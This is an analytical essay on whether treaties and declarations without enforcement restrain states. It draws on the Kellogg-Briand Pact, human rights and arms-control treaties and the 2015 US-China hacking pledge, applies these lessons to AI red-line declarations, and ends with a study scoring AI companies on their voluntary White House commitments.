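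The statements look less like a cascade than the landmine ban did. In 1997 each new supporter of the ban accepted the same rule as the one before, whereas each meeting in autumn 2026 produced a new text, and none of these texts prohibited a particular use or behaviour. The Paris declaration and the Call for Control would together have the support of 37 states, or 19 per cent of the UN, if Macron's 18 leaders all signed for different countries and Canada was the only country behind both. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the September statements and asked for measures they lacked, including a halt to AI systems that improve themselves and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

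## The dispute over the 1928 pact that outlawed war

In August 1928 fifteen governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris, renouncing war. Unlike the AI texts of autumn 2026, the pact prohibited something specific, but it had no means of enforcement. By the end of 1941 all but one of the original signatories were at war. Historians have often cited the pact as the standard example of an empty declaration. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued instead that the pact was "among the most transformative events of human history", because it led states to give up conquest. If they are right, an unenforced red line can matter a great deal even after its signatories have ignored it.

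### Two articles and an unwritten exception

The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (IILJ, 1928) has only two substantive sentences. In the first, the parties condemn "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renounce it as a tool of national policy. In the second, they agree to settle all their disputes by peaceful means. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and 63 nations eventually joined.

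The treaty was legally binding, but it created no body to decide who had broken it and set no penalty. Its supporters disagreed about whether it should have set one, as Jackson, Gorman and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Roundtable XXI-15*, a debate about Hathaway and Shapiro's book. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer who had campaigned for years to outlaw war, thought using force to uphold the ban would defeat its purpose. James Shotwell, a historian who helped start the negotiations, wanted a system of law backed by force.

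The pact's text makes no exception for self-defence, but governments understood it to contain one. Frank Kellogg, the US secretary of state, told the Senate that the treaty left the right of self-defence intact, and told the French there was no need to write this down. He also said a country under attack would owe its attacker nothing under the pact, and that the United States could still enforce the Monroe Doctrine, its policy of keeping European powers from intervening in the Americas. Japan later relied on these assurances when it used force in China, as Glennon (2017) notes in *How Not to End War*, a critical review of the book.

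Under the pact, each government could judge for itself whether it was acting in self-defence, much as OpenAI would judge whether it had met its own conditions for relaxing safeguards. An essay of the time in the Virginia Quarterly Review called it "preposterous" to claim that the pact renounced war without qualification. The pact is still in force, but the law professor Matthew Waxman argues in a Council on Foreign Relations post that it has little continuing value, because almost every state that uses force claims self-defence or some other overriding justification.

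### From Manchuria to Nuremberg

Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. Governments that had just renounced war could hardly go to war to enforce the pact. *The Internationalists vs. the Realists and Neocons* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2017) describes how the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, responded instead. In January 1932 he told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise "any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by breaking the pact. The League of Nations, which the United States had never joined, soon took the same position. This refusal to recognise conquests became known as the Stimson doctrine.

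Japan nevertheless kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945. It had not declared war there, and Italy did not declare war when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Britain recognised Italy's conquest in 1938. A National Review commentary blames the pact for encouraging aggressors not to declare war, and for making early military action against Hitler seem illegal. The first charge is plausible, since this is the kind of evasion that Búzás describes. The second is weaker, because Britain and France had lost more than two million soldiers between 1914 and 1918, which was reason enough to hesitate.

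Among the original signatories, only Ireland stayed out of the Second World War. But Hathaway and Shapiro found that officials still used the pact during the war. In 1940 Hersch Lauterpacht, a professor of international law in England, told Americans that the pact had changed the law of neutrality. If aggression was illegal, he argued, a neutral state no longer had to treat the aggressor and the victim alike. The US attorney general, Robert Jackson, used this argument in 1941 to defend supplying arms to Britain.

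Jackson returned to the pact in November 1945 as chief American prosecutor of the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. The defendants could object that starting a war had not been a crime when they started theirs. Jackson replied that the law had changed since the First World War, and The Jackson List's *The World Outlaws War (1928)* (2018) describes the pact as the legal "spine" of the prosecution. But the pact only partly answered this objection, because it made war illegal for states without providing for the punishment of individuals. John Mueller, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Jackson and colleagues' roundtable, thinks the victors would have held the trials even without the pact.

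The UN Charter of 1945 went further than the pact by banning the threat of force as well as its use. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, the man who ghost-wrote the pact also wrote the first draft of the Charter and copied some of the pact's language into it. Glennon instead traces the Charter's key phrases, "territorial integrity" and "political independence", to the Covenant of the League of Nations, which states had ratified nearly a decade before the pact.

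### How a ban on war could end conquest

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that before 1928, international law treated war as a way of righting wrongs, somewhat like a lawsuit. A state that claimed another had injured it could go to war and keep the land it took as compensation. Other rules followed from treating war as a legal remedy. Courts couldn't punish leaders for using it, and an outsider that penalised only one side was interfering with a legitimate process. When states made war illegal, these rules lost their justification, and within seventeen years governments had begun to replace them.

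| Question | Rule before 1928 | Rule that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns conquered land? | The conqueror | The state that lost it |
| Can a court try leaders for starting a war? | No | Yes, for aggression |
| May an outsider penalise only the aggressor? | No, neutrals must be impartial | Yes, with economic sanctions |
| May a state threaten war to get its way? | Yes | No |

Hathaway and Shapiro think the new rules made conquest less profitable, but they don't claim that governments became more law-abiding. A conqueror whose title to territory nobody accepts has trouble selling the resources it has seized, and may be unable to get mail delivered.

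Suppose, with invented numbers, that a province is worth 10 to a conqueror if other states recognise its title and 4 if they don't, and that the conqueror loses 6 in taking it. It ends up 4 ahead with recognition and 2 behind without it. No single outside state can reduce the province's value that far by refusing recognition alone, so each has more reason to refuse if it expects the others to refuse too. A public rule can create that expectation, as McAdams's theory of focal points would predict. The aggressor's promise to follow the rule may be worthless, but other states can still use the rule to decide which gains not to recognise.

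Stephen Walt, a leading realist, was unconvinced and asked for a case in which the law had kept a state from a war that was in its interests. Duck of Minerva's *Philosophy of Law and the Decline of War* replies that such a case would not support the book's argument. If the law works by changing what states stand to gain, states that hold back will usually seem to do so out of self-interest. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because realists would also expect states to act out of self-interest. The best evidence would be records of leaders who considered taking land and decided against it because they expected other states to refuse to recognise the conquest.

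### Counting conquests

To measure the change, Hathaway and Shapiro compiled more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014 and identified those that involved force. They reported the main results in the roundtable. The figure for the middle period comes from Seva Gunitsky's War on the Rocks review, *The False Dawn of International Law*.

| Period | Conquests per year | Land taken per year |
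|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 sq km |
| 1929–1948 | 1.15 | Slightly less |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 sq km |

The average state's yearly chance of losing land to a conqueror fell from 1.33 to 0.17 per cent, or from about once in 75 years to once in nearly 600, according to the two authors' article *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, reprinted in Gulf News. The risk to each state fell further than the number of conquests partly because there are now many more states.

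The rate of conquest hardly changed for twenty years after the pact, so Gunitsky concludes that whatever ended conquest began to work in the late 1940s. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that states reversed almost all the conquests made between 1929 and 1948. China got Manchuria back and Ethiopia regained its independence, although both had lost their land well before 1939. To Hathaway and Shapiro, this suggests that the Allies were restoring the borders of 1928 rather than those from just before the war.

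Gunitsky and Glennon's simpler explanation is that the Axis powers lost. Defeat explains why Germany, Italy and Japan gave up their conquests, but not why the United States, Britain and France kept so little land when past victors had often kept much more. The pact may have contributed to that restraint, though the Soviet Union, which had also joined, kept large territories.

Nicholas Mulder, a historian of sanctions, found a different problem with the dates. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, he shows that conquest fell steeply before the pact, which the average for 1816 to 1928 obscures. Between March 1921 and April 1928, only two transfers of territory involved force. The United States annexed a reef in the Pacific, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic. The two territories covered about 2,850 square kilometres, or roughly 400 a year. Conquest had almost stopped before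 states signed the pact, and it resumed three years afterwards.

Glennon objects that Hathaway and Shapiro define conquest too narrowly. They exclude wars that an international organisation carried out or approved, wars of independence, threats that made a state surrender without fighting, cases where the victor didn't claim sovereignty, and cases where one side was completely defeated. Glennon says that North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 therefore don't count. Excluding Iraq is reasonable, since the United States never annexed any of it, but it is harder to defend excluding total defeats, because a state that takes all of its neighbour's territory has conquered more than one that takes a province.

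The historian Stephen Wertheim complained that the authors had "moved the goalposts", since the pact never mentions conquest and its purpose was to end war. Its record is much worse by that standard. Glennon cites a count of 37 wars between states in the seven decades before the pact and 45 in the seven decades after it. He also calculates that battle deaths averaged about 224,000 per war for wars starting between 1820 and 1929, and about 449,000 for those starting between 1930 and 2004.

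Both comparisons are weaker evidence against the pact than they seem. The number of states has nearly tripled since 1928, so many more pairs of states could fight. The averages also depend heavily on the deadliest war. Without the Second World War, the later figure falls to about 104,000, although the First World War inflates the earlier figure in the same way. Hathaway and Shapiro reply to Wertheim that gaining land was one of the main reasons for going to war, so making conquest unprofitable removed a motive. They admit that other kinds of aggressive war have continued.

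### Other reasons why conquest declined

Walt and other critics point to other changes around 1945. Nuclear weapons made war between major powers potentially suicidal, and American alliances protected many weaker countries. Growing trade made it cheaper to buy resources than to seize them. Decolonisation ended the wars by which European states had acquired much of their territory.

Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rules began to change in 1932, before NATO or the atomic bomb existed. They add that power alone can't explain why the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to take land. In 1846 it had gone to war with Mexico over unpaid debts and taken what is now the American Southwest as payment. But Brazeal notes in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* that the Hague Conventions of 1907 had banned wars to collect debts two decades before the pact.

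Mueller thinks attitudes to war changed before the pact. Before 1914, serious writers in Europe and America praised war as noble and healthy, and after 1918 hardly anyone did. In his view the pact put an existing norm into law, and the world would have turned out much the same without it. Hathaway and Shapiro partly agree. They compare the pact to Edison's light bulb, which somebody else would have invented if he hadn't. But they see no reason why Stimson would have refused to recognise Japan's conquest without a pact to cite.

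That isn't so hard to imagine. In 1915 the United States had already refused to recognise agreements that Japan was imposing on China, on the grounds that they infringed China's integrity and American treaty rights. The comparison with Edison also weakens the claim that the pact remade the world. If states would have outlawed war soon afterwards anyway, the pact brought the change forward by perhaps a decade or two, which is an achievement, but a much smaller one.

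Mulder argues that the pact suited countries already satisfied with their borders. In 1928 the Western powers controlled much of the world, and a ban on conquest protected what they had conquered. In Downs's terms, the treaty was shallow for Britain and France, which had little reason to attack anyone, and deep for Germany, Italy and Japan, which wanted more land. Those three broke it, as Downs would predict for a treaty without enforcement.

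Other scholars credit a norm against conquest but don't trace it mainly to 1928. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argues that it emerged after the First World War and won general acceptance between 1945 and the mid-1970s. He attributes its spread partly to self-interest, because governments with weak armies gained from a rule that protected their borders. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, finds that whole states disappeared about once every three years between 1816 and 1945 and only rarely since. She emphasises the United States' role in promoting and defending the norm. On her account, the rule always had some enforcement after 1945, because the strongest country usually wanted others to keep it.

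### Small seizures

Dan Altman, a political scientist, disputes how much conquest has declined. Ardeshir Pezeshk explains in a Duck of Minerva post that the standard data on territorial change leave out failed attempts to take land, so Altman collected both successful and failed attempts. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that states now rarely try to take over whole countries but still often try to seize parts of them. Before 1945, an aggressor typically started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, aggressors have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped that the other side wouldn't fight back.

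These aggressors increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no soldiers. Altman concludes that states avoid acts likely to start a war, rather than changes to borders. He thinks conquest declined because war declined, whereas Hathaway and Shapiro suggest the opposite. His new book extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

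The Economist reports from Altman's data that violent bids for territory, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, have fallen from about one a year to almost none. People are therefore much less likely to come under foreign rule. But if a norm against all conquest had caused this decline, small seizures should have declined too. Small seizures also fit the behaviour one would expect of governments seeking gains that nobody else thinks worth a fight. Developers could likewise cross an AI red line in steps too small for anyone to penalise.

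### Ukraine and the value of recognition

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, most states refused to recognise the annexation, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. Hathaway and Shapiro predicted in 2017 that the peninsula's economy would wither while the rest of the world rejected Russia's claim. Mueller thought the seizure increasingly looked like a one-off. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and claimed to annex four more regions, although President Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty in 2003 that defined the border between the two countries in detail.

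Eight years without recognition had not persuaded Russia that conquest was pointless. In the invented example, a province worth 7 even without recognition is still worth taking at a cost of 6. A ruler who wants land for its history or its military position may value it that highly, since neither depends on foreign banks or tourists.

The reaction to the annexations is still consistent with a norm against conquest. *Legitimate land grabs* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) reports that an overwhelming number of UN members rejected them, though their outrage has since weakened. It also says that President Trump's talk of acquiring Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal has further reduced confidence in American opposition to conquest. If Fazal is right about the American role, this loss of confidence matters more than another country breaking the rule.

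In a March 2025 article, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal warned that other powers might be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other states recognise Russia's claim to it. Those states have a legal reason to refuse recognition. Under the 1969 convention on treaties, an agreement signed because of an unlawful use of force is void, so Ukraine's signature on a peace deal might not settle who owns the land. But governments that want the war to end could recognise the transfer anyway, as Britain did with Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938.

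### What carries over to AI

Writers on military AI occasionally mention the pact. Lone Star's *Rule of Law, and Military History and "Meaningful Human Control"* (2024), a company blog post, places it in a history of attempts to regulate war, and says that negotiators in 1907 found aircraft and gas too new to deal with. The pact resembles AI red lines more closely than this history suggests, because it too was a short prohibition that left its signatories to judge their own conduct. But it had advantages that AI declarations mostly lack.

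The pact was a binding treaty, so Stimson could tell Japan that it had broken an obligation it had ratified, and Jackson could tell a court that Germany had done the same. If China or the United States let software decide to launch a nuclear weapon, other governments could only accuse it of going back on a joint statement. The pact also named the forbidden act, whereas the Paris declaration names none, so a government following Stimson's example would struggle to say which outcomes to reject. UNESCO's call for a ban on social scoring would make that easier because it names a specific practice, even though it isn't binding.

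If Hathaway and Shapiro are right, the pact influenced states mainly through penalties that other governments added later. The loss of market access that the IDAIS scientists and Macron proposed could serve as a similar penalty for crossing an AI red line. It would hurt a company that needs foreign customers much more than a government that uses AI to watch its own population or gain a military advantage, because the government's system works just as well without foreign approval. The Stimson doctrine had the same weakness against rulers who wanted land for its own sake.

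Everyone could also see that Japan's army was in Manchuria, even if governments could argue about whether it was acting in self-defence. A breach of an AI red line may be less visible, and other governments can't refuse to recognise gains they don't know about.

Even by its defenders' account, the pact worked only after about two decades, a world war that killed some 70 million people, and a victory by the side that wanted the rule. Hathaway and Shapiro call it the beginning of a transformation and accept that it could not have worked alone. AI red lines against ordinary abuses, such as social scoring, could fail for a similar period and still be useful to later governments. A red line against losing control of a superintelligent system might not, because the first serious breach could leave nobody able to enforce it.

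## What studies of treaties without enforcement find

The 1928 pact alone can't show whether it restrained anyone, because we can't observe what states would have done without it. Researchers who study many treaties can at least compare states that joined with states that didn't. Most of these treaties are legally binding, but many carry no penalties and give outsiders little power to inspect. AI declarations usually aren't even legally binding, so evidence that these treaties do little to restrain states would also be a reason to doubt the declarations.

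### Who signs

Such comparisons mislead when the states that sign already differ from the rest. Suppose 100 states, 40 of which use social scoring, consider a ban on it, and the ban changes no state's conduct. A researcher's findings then depend entirely on which states sign.

| Who signs | Signatories that comply | Other states that comply | Apparent effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 60 non-users, 10 of the 40 users | 83 per cent | 25 per cent | 58 points better |
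| 20 of the 60 non-users, 30 of the 40 users | 40 per cent | 80 per cent | 40 points worse |

In the first row, states mostly sign agreements to do what they already intend to do, which is the problem Downs and colleagues raised. If the ban did persuade two of the ten users to stop, its apparent effect would be 62 points, but its true effect on signatories would be about 3. In the second row, offenders sign to improve their image, so the ban seems to do harm even though it has no effect.

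Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares treaty signing to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. She studies Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which members can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The IMF neither rewards members directly for signing nor punishes those that refuse. Between 1967 and 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for other states. Beth Simmons concluded in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions, even after she accounted for the differences she could measure.

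But the IMF usually urges members to sign only after they have removed their restrictions. Von Stein found that among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent before they signed. In their last four years outside the agreement, they already behaved like signatories. She also tried to account statistically for motives nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and found that the promise itself had little effect.

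Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them afterwards. They also objected that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about the data, and argued that selection explained little of the gap between the two estimates. A state may also lift its restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, and a comparison that starts at the signature would miss that part of the treaty's effect.

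### Human rights treaties

The UN's human rights treaties are the closest thing to a large test of unenforced promises. Committees review reports on member governments but can't punish them. Other states can't usefully retaliate in kind either, because torturing their own citizens wouldn't pressure another government to stop.

*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* finds that in an average year between 1987 and 2004, 83 per cent of states violated the Convention Against Torture and 42 per cent did so systematically. Among democracies, the figures were 77 and 30 per cent. The convention often failed, but these figures don't measure how much torture there would have been without it.

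In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway studied 166 nations over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. She estimated how each state would normally behave given its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and record in the previous year, then checked whether states that had ratified a treaty did better than that estimate. She found no treaty for which they reliably did. States that had ratified the Genocide Convention did worse than expected, as did those that had ratified the Convention Against Torture in one version of the analysis. Full democracies sometimes did better than expected after ratifying, though not on torture.

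Hathaway suggests that ratifying a treaty lets a government express a position. If other governments reward that position and hardly check the government's conduct, it can ratify to relieve pressure to make difficult changes. Critics of safety-washing say much the same about AI companies. Hathaway acknowledged, however, that her results might occur because governments with poor records are more inclined to ratify, as in the second row of the table above.

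Her data also show that governments distinguish between promises that bring some scrutiny and promises that bring none. States that join the Convention Against Torture can choose to accept Article 21, which lets other members file complaints against them. The table gives the share of relatively democratic countries that accepted the convention and the share that accepted Article 21, grouped by how much torture they practised.

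| Torture rating | Ratified the convention | Accepted complaints under Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 49 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 3 | 47 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 4 | 40 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 5 (most) | 51 per cent | 2 per cent |

The worst offenders joined the convention as readily as the best-behaved countries, but almost none of them accepted Article 21, its optional complaints procedure. No state had ever used the procedure, so even a faint prospect of scrutiny seems to have put them off. Hathaway found no sign that accepting it improved a country's conduct. Acceptance did help outsiders tell which governments meant what they had signed. An optional inspection clause might do the same for an AI declaration.

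Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and scored each on a five-point scale of repression. States that had ratified more of the six core UN treaties were slightly more repressive than otherwise similar states, but the difference was not statistically significant once the model accounted for changes that affected all countries in a given year. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. In the main model, membership of roughly 230 such organisations offset the estimated increase in repression associated with ratifying one more treaty, and citizens of the average state belonged to nearly 500.

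Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Governments ratify for show and may gain cover for worse abuses, but the treaties also give campaigners a standard to use against them. The statistics couldn't show whether ratifying made governments more abusive or whether governments that were already becoming more abusive ratified.

Simmons (2009) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She found the largest improvements under human rights treaties in countries that were neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies. These improvements covered torture, civil rights, women's rights and children's rights. She argued that people in these countries have both a motive to use a treaty and a chance of succeeding. People in settled democracies already have most of the rights a treaty lists, while people in settled autocracies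 badly want those rights but have little chance of getting them by protest. She supported the statistics with case studies, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel.

Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, cites research by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink that found much more human rights litigation in countries that had made specific treaty commitments. Domestic courts may therefore provide some enforcement of treaties that nobody enforces internationally. Most AI declarations, however, give citizens few grounds to sue.

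### When the monitors become stricter

Much of this research uses scores based on yearly reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argued that these reports have become stricter because monitors look harder for abuse, reach more places and count more acts as abuse. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights said in 1999 that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had earlier considered only inhuman and degrading. A government that behaved identically in 1981 and 2001 could therefore get a worse score in 2001, when it was also more likely to have ratified the Convention Against Torture.

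Fariss built a model that lets the monitors' standard change over time. As a baseline, he used five records of executions and mass killings, because their compilers revise them as new evidence appears. States that had ratified the convention had worse records on abuses such as torture and killing when he assumed a constant standard, but better records when he let it change. The difference between the two results was statistically clear, but the positive estimate wasn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Fariss doesn't treat it as proof that ratification improved states' records, since governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, Fariss (2017) later reported that the positive relationship held under a variety of measures and models.

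David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that his model gives too much weight to rare mass killings. When they replaced the scores for lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers, they still got the same improving trend. Both the claim that these treaties make torture worse and any confident claim that they reduce it now look doubtful. Researchers who count AI incidents will have a similar problem, because a rise after a declaration could mean more breaches or better detection.

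### The results of 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that was the first attempt to combine the statistical research on all kinds of treaties. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the ten-year project went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier.

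*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature that negotiators control that seemed to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If that carries over to AI, the evaluators and incident reports that governments began to discuss in 2026 will achieve little unless a party that fails an evaluation faces consequences.

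The analysis has the same weaknesses as the studies it combines. The Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to be the most harmful treaty, partly because members had lower Amnesty ratings, a kind of evidence Fariss distrusts. Selection may also explain some of the apparent benefit of enforcement, since governments are more willing to accept penalties in treaties they expect to keep.

Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour, through contact with other governments and public attention. Another possible explanation, based on von Stein's study of IMF members, is that states reform first and sign afterwards. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries were also more effective. Poirier thinks small groups may be more like-minded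 or feel more accountable to one another, but large groups may also weaken the text until everyone can sign it.

### Poison gas

Average results across treaties may not show how a particular prohibition works. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but provides for no inspections or penalties. Many members reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use these weapons first.

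The main powers in Europe had gas when they entered the Second World War or acquired it soon after. The Nazis murdered people with gas on a vast scale in extermination camps, but the powers did not use it against one another's armies or cities. Deterrence could explain this restraint, since Britain and Germany could have gassed each other's cities, and President Franklin Roosevelt publicly threatened in 1943 to retaliate for any gas attack on the Allies. It doesn't easily explain why American forces didn't use gas in the bloody battles for Japanese-held islands, even though the United States had never ratified the protocol and by 1945 Japan could hardly retaliate.

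The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes much of the restraint to military culture. He compared the use of gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships. A 1936 protocol, also without penalties, required submarines to get crews and passengers to safety before sinking such ships. Germany abandoned the rule within the first year of the war, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Legro argues that raiding shipping was part of how the German navy fought, whereas armies disliked gas because it was awkward to handle and did not suit their plans for a war of movement.

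Richard Price gives more weight to the norm against gas. Governments had treated gas differently from other weapons since a declaration at The Hague in 1899, before armies had used it on any scale, and people later came to see it as shameful. In his account, this stigma made leaders reluctant to prepare for gas warfare, so their forces were less ready to wage it. If Price is right, the stigma helped form the military habits that Legro describes, and the two explanations overlap.

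Several governments used gas despite the ban. Italy used it against Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used it in China. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. UN investigators confirmed the Iraqi attacks and the Security Council condemned them in 1986, but it imposed no penalty, and Iraq continued until the war ended in 1988. The victims had little or no ability to retaliate with gas, and no outside power punished the attackers. The lack of enforcement therefore explains these breaches quite well. In Europe, the threat of retaliation partly substituted for enforcement.

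### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further and bans developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Members can complain about one another to the UN Security Council, but its five permanent members can veto any action. The Soviet Union, one of those five, greatly expanded its programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

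In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992, after a senior scientist defected and described it to British intelligence.

The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention, so it had to change little to comply. The Soviet Union had to change much more, and Downs would have expected such a deep commitment to need enforcement.

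The lack of verification largely explains how the programme stayed hidden for so long, but inspectors might not have prevented it. Vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants, and the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty with intrusive inspections. Secrecy also encouraged Soviet suspicion of the United States. Ken Alibek, a leading scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. Some people who broke the ban may therefore have thought they were only matching what the Americans were doing.

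Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Almost all states have now joined the convention, and none openly claims to have biological weapons. This suggests a strong norm, but a state can respect such a norm in public while breaking it in secret, as the Soviet government did.

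### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. It resembled an AI red line more closely than the two weapons treaties did, because it was not legally binding, prohibited one specific practice and concerned software. It had no inspectors either, but private security firms were already tracing break-ins for their clients.

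One of these firms, FireEye, reported in June 2016 on 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed to be based in China. The monthly number had fallen from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall had begun by the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and prosecuting corrupt officials, which may have stopped soldiers from hacking for private profit. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the fall may be due to groups becoming better at hiding.

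The restraint, whatever its cause, lasted two or three years at most. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the United States charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries.

The pledge had no formal enforcement, but weeks before Xi's visit, American officials had told reporters that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from hacking. That threat probably did more to persuade China to make the pledge than a new belief that commercial spying was wrong. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect. The return of hacking fits the view that unenforced promises fail once the pressure behind them weakens, but worsening relations might have undone a formal agreement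 too.

### Where unenforced rules did better

Unenforced rules seem to last longest when the parties can respond to a breach themselves. Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties in the 2022 analysis worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives a likely reason. Parties to trade agreements exchange benefits, so a state that raises a barrier risks losing what it got in return. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. In disarmament, each state has an interest in the others' compliance, which makes independent inspection important.

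Rival AI developers could sometimes respond to a breach by committing the same breach, but a government could not deter another government's mass surveillance by watching its own citizens more closely.

Rules also worked better when the people they protected could see breaches and organise against them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's study of the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding 1975 agreement in which the Soviet bloc and Western states promised, among other things, to respect human rights. The communist governments treated the human rights promises as meaningless, but dissidents formed groups to monitor compliance and used the promises to press for political change. This is among the best evidence that non-binding agreements can matter, though the Soviet authorities jailed many of the monitors and the bloc collapsed for other reasons as well.

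A voluntary code that the World Health Organization adopted in 2010 had less success. It discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from poor countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that most informants in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy, both after eleven months and after four years. To explain this, the paper cites earlier work which found that such agreements need members whose own interests favour compliance, institutions that encourage it or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups that campaign for it. AI red lines already have campaigners but mostly lack such institutions, and self-interest supports some of the lines much better than others.

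## Whether AI pledges without enforcement have been kept

The older AI declarations are between two and five years old, old enough to ask whether their signatories have kept them. Companies publish a good deal about their own conduct, so researchers have been able to score them. Much less is known about governments, particularly on weapons and policing.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included looking for dangerous capabilities in their models, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labeling AI-made images and sound, and protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

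Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording, such as "advancing privacy".

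The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and sound, averaging 92 per cent. But half of them made no models that produce either, and some got these points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 scoring zero. They averaged 34 per cent on rewards for reporting flaws, which is surprising because a company that offers a reward normally wants people to know about it.

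These scores measure disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public. A company with excellent security might say little about it for fear of helping thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. An average of 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean companies kept about half their promises.

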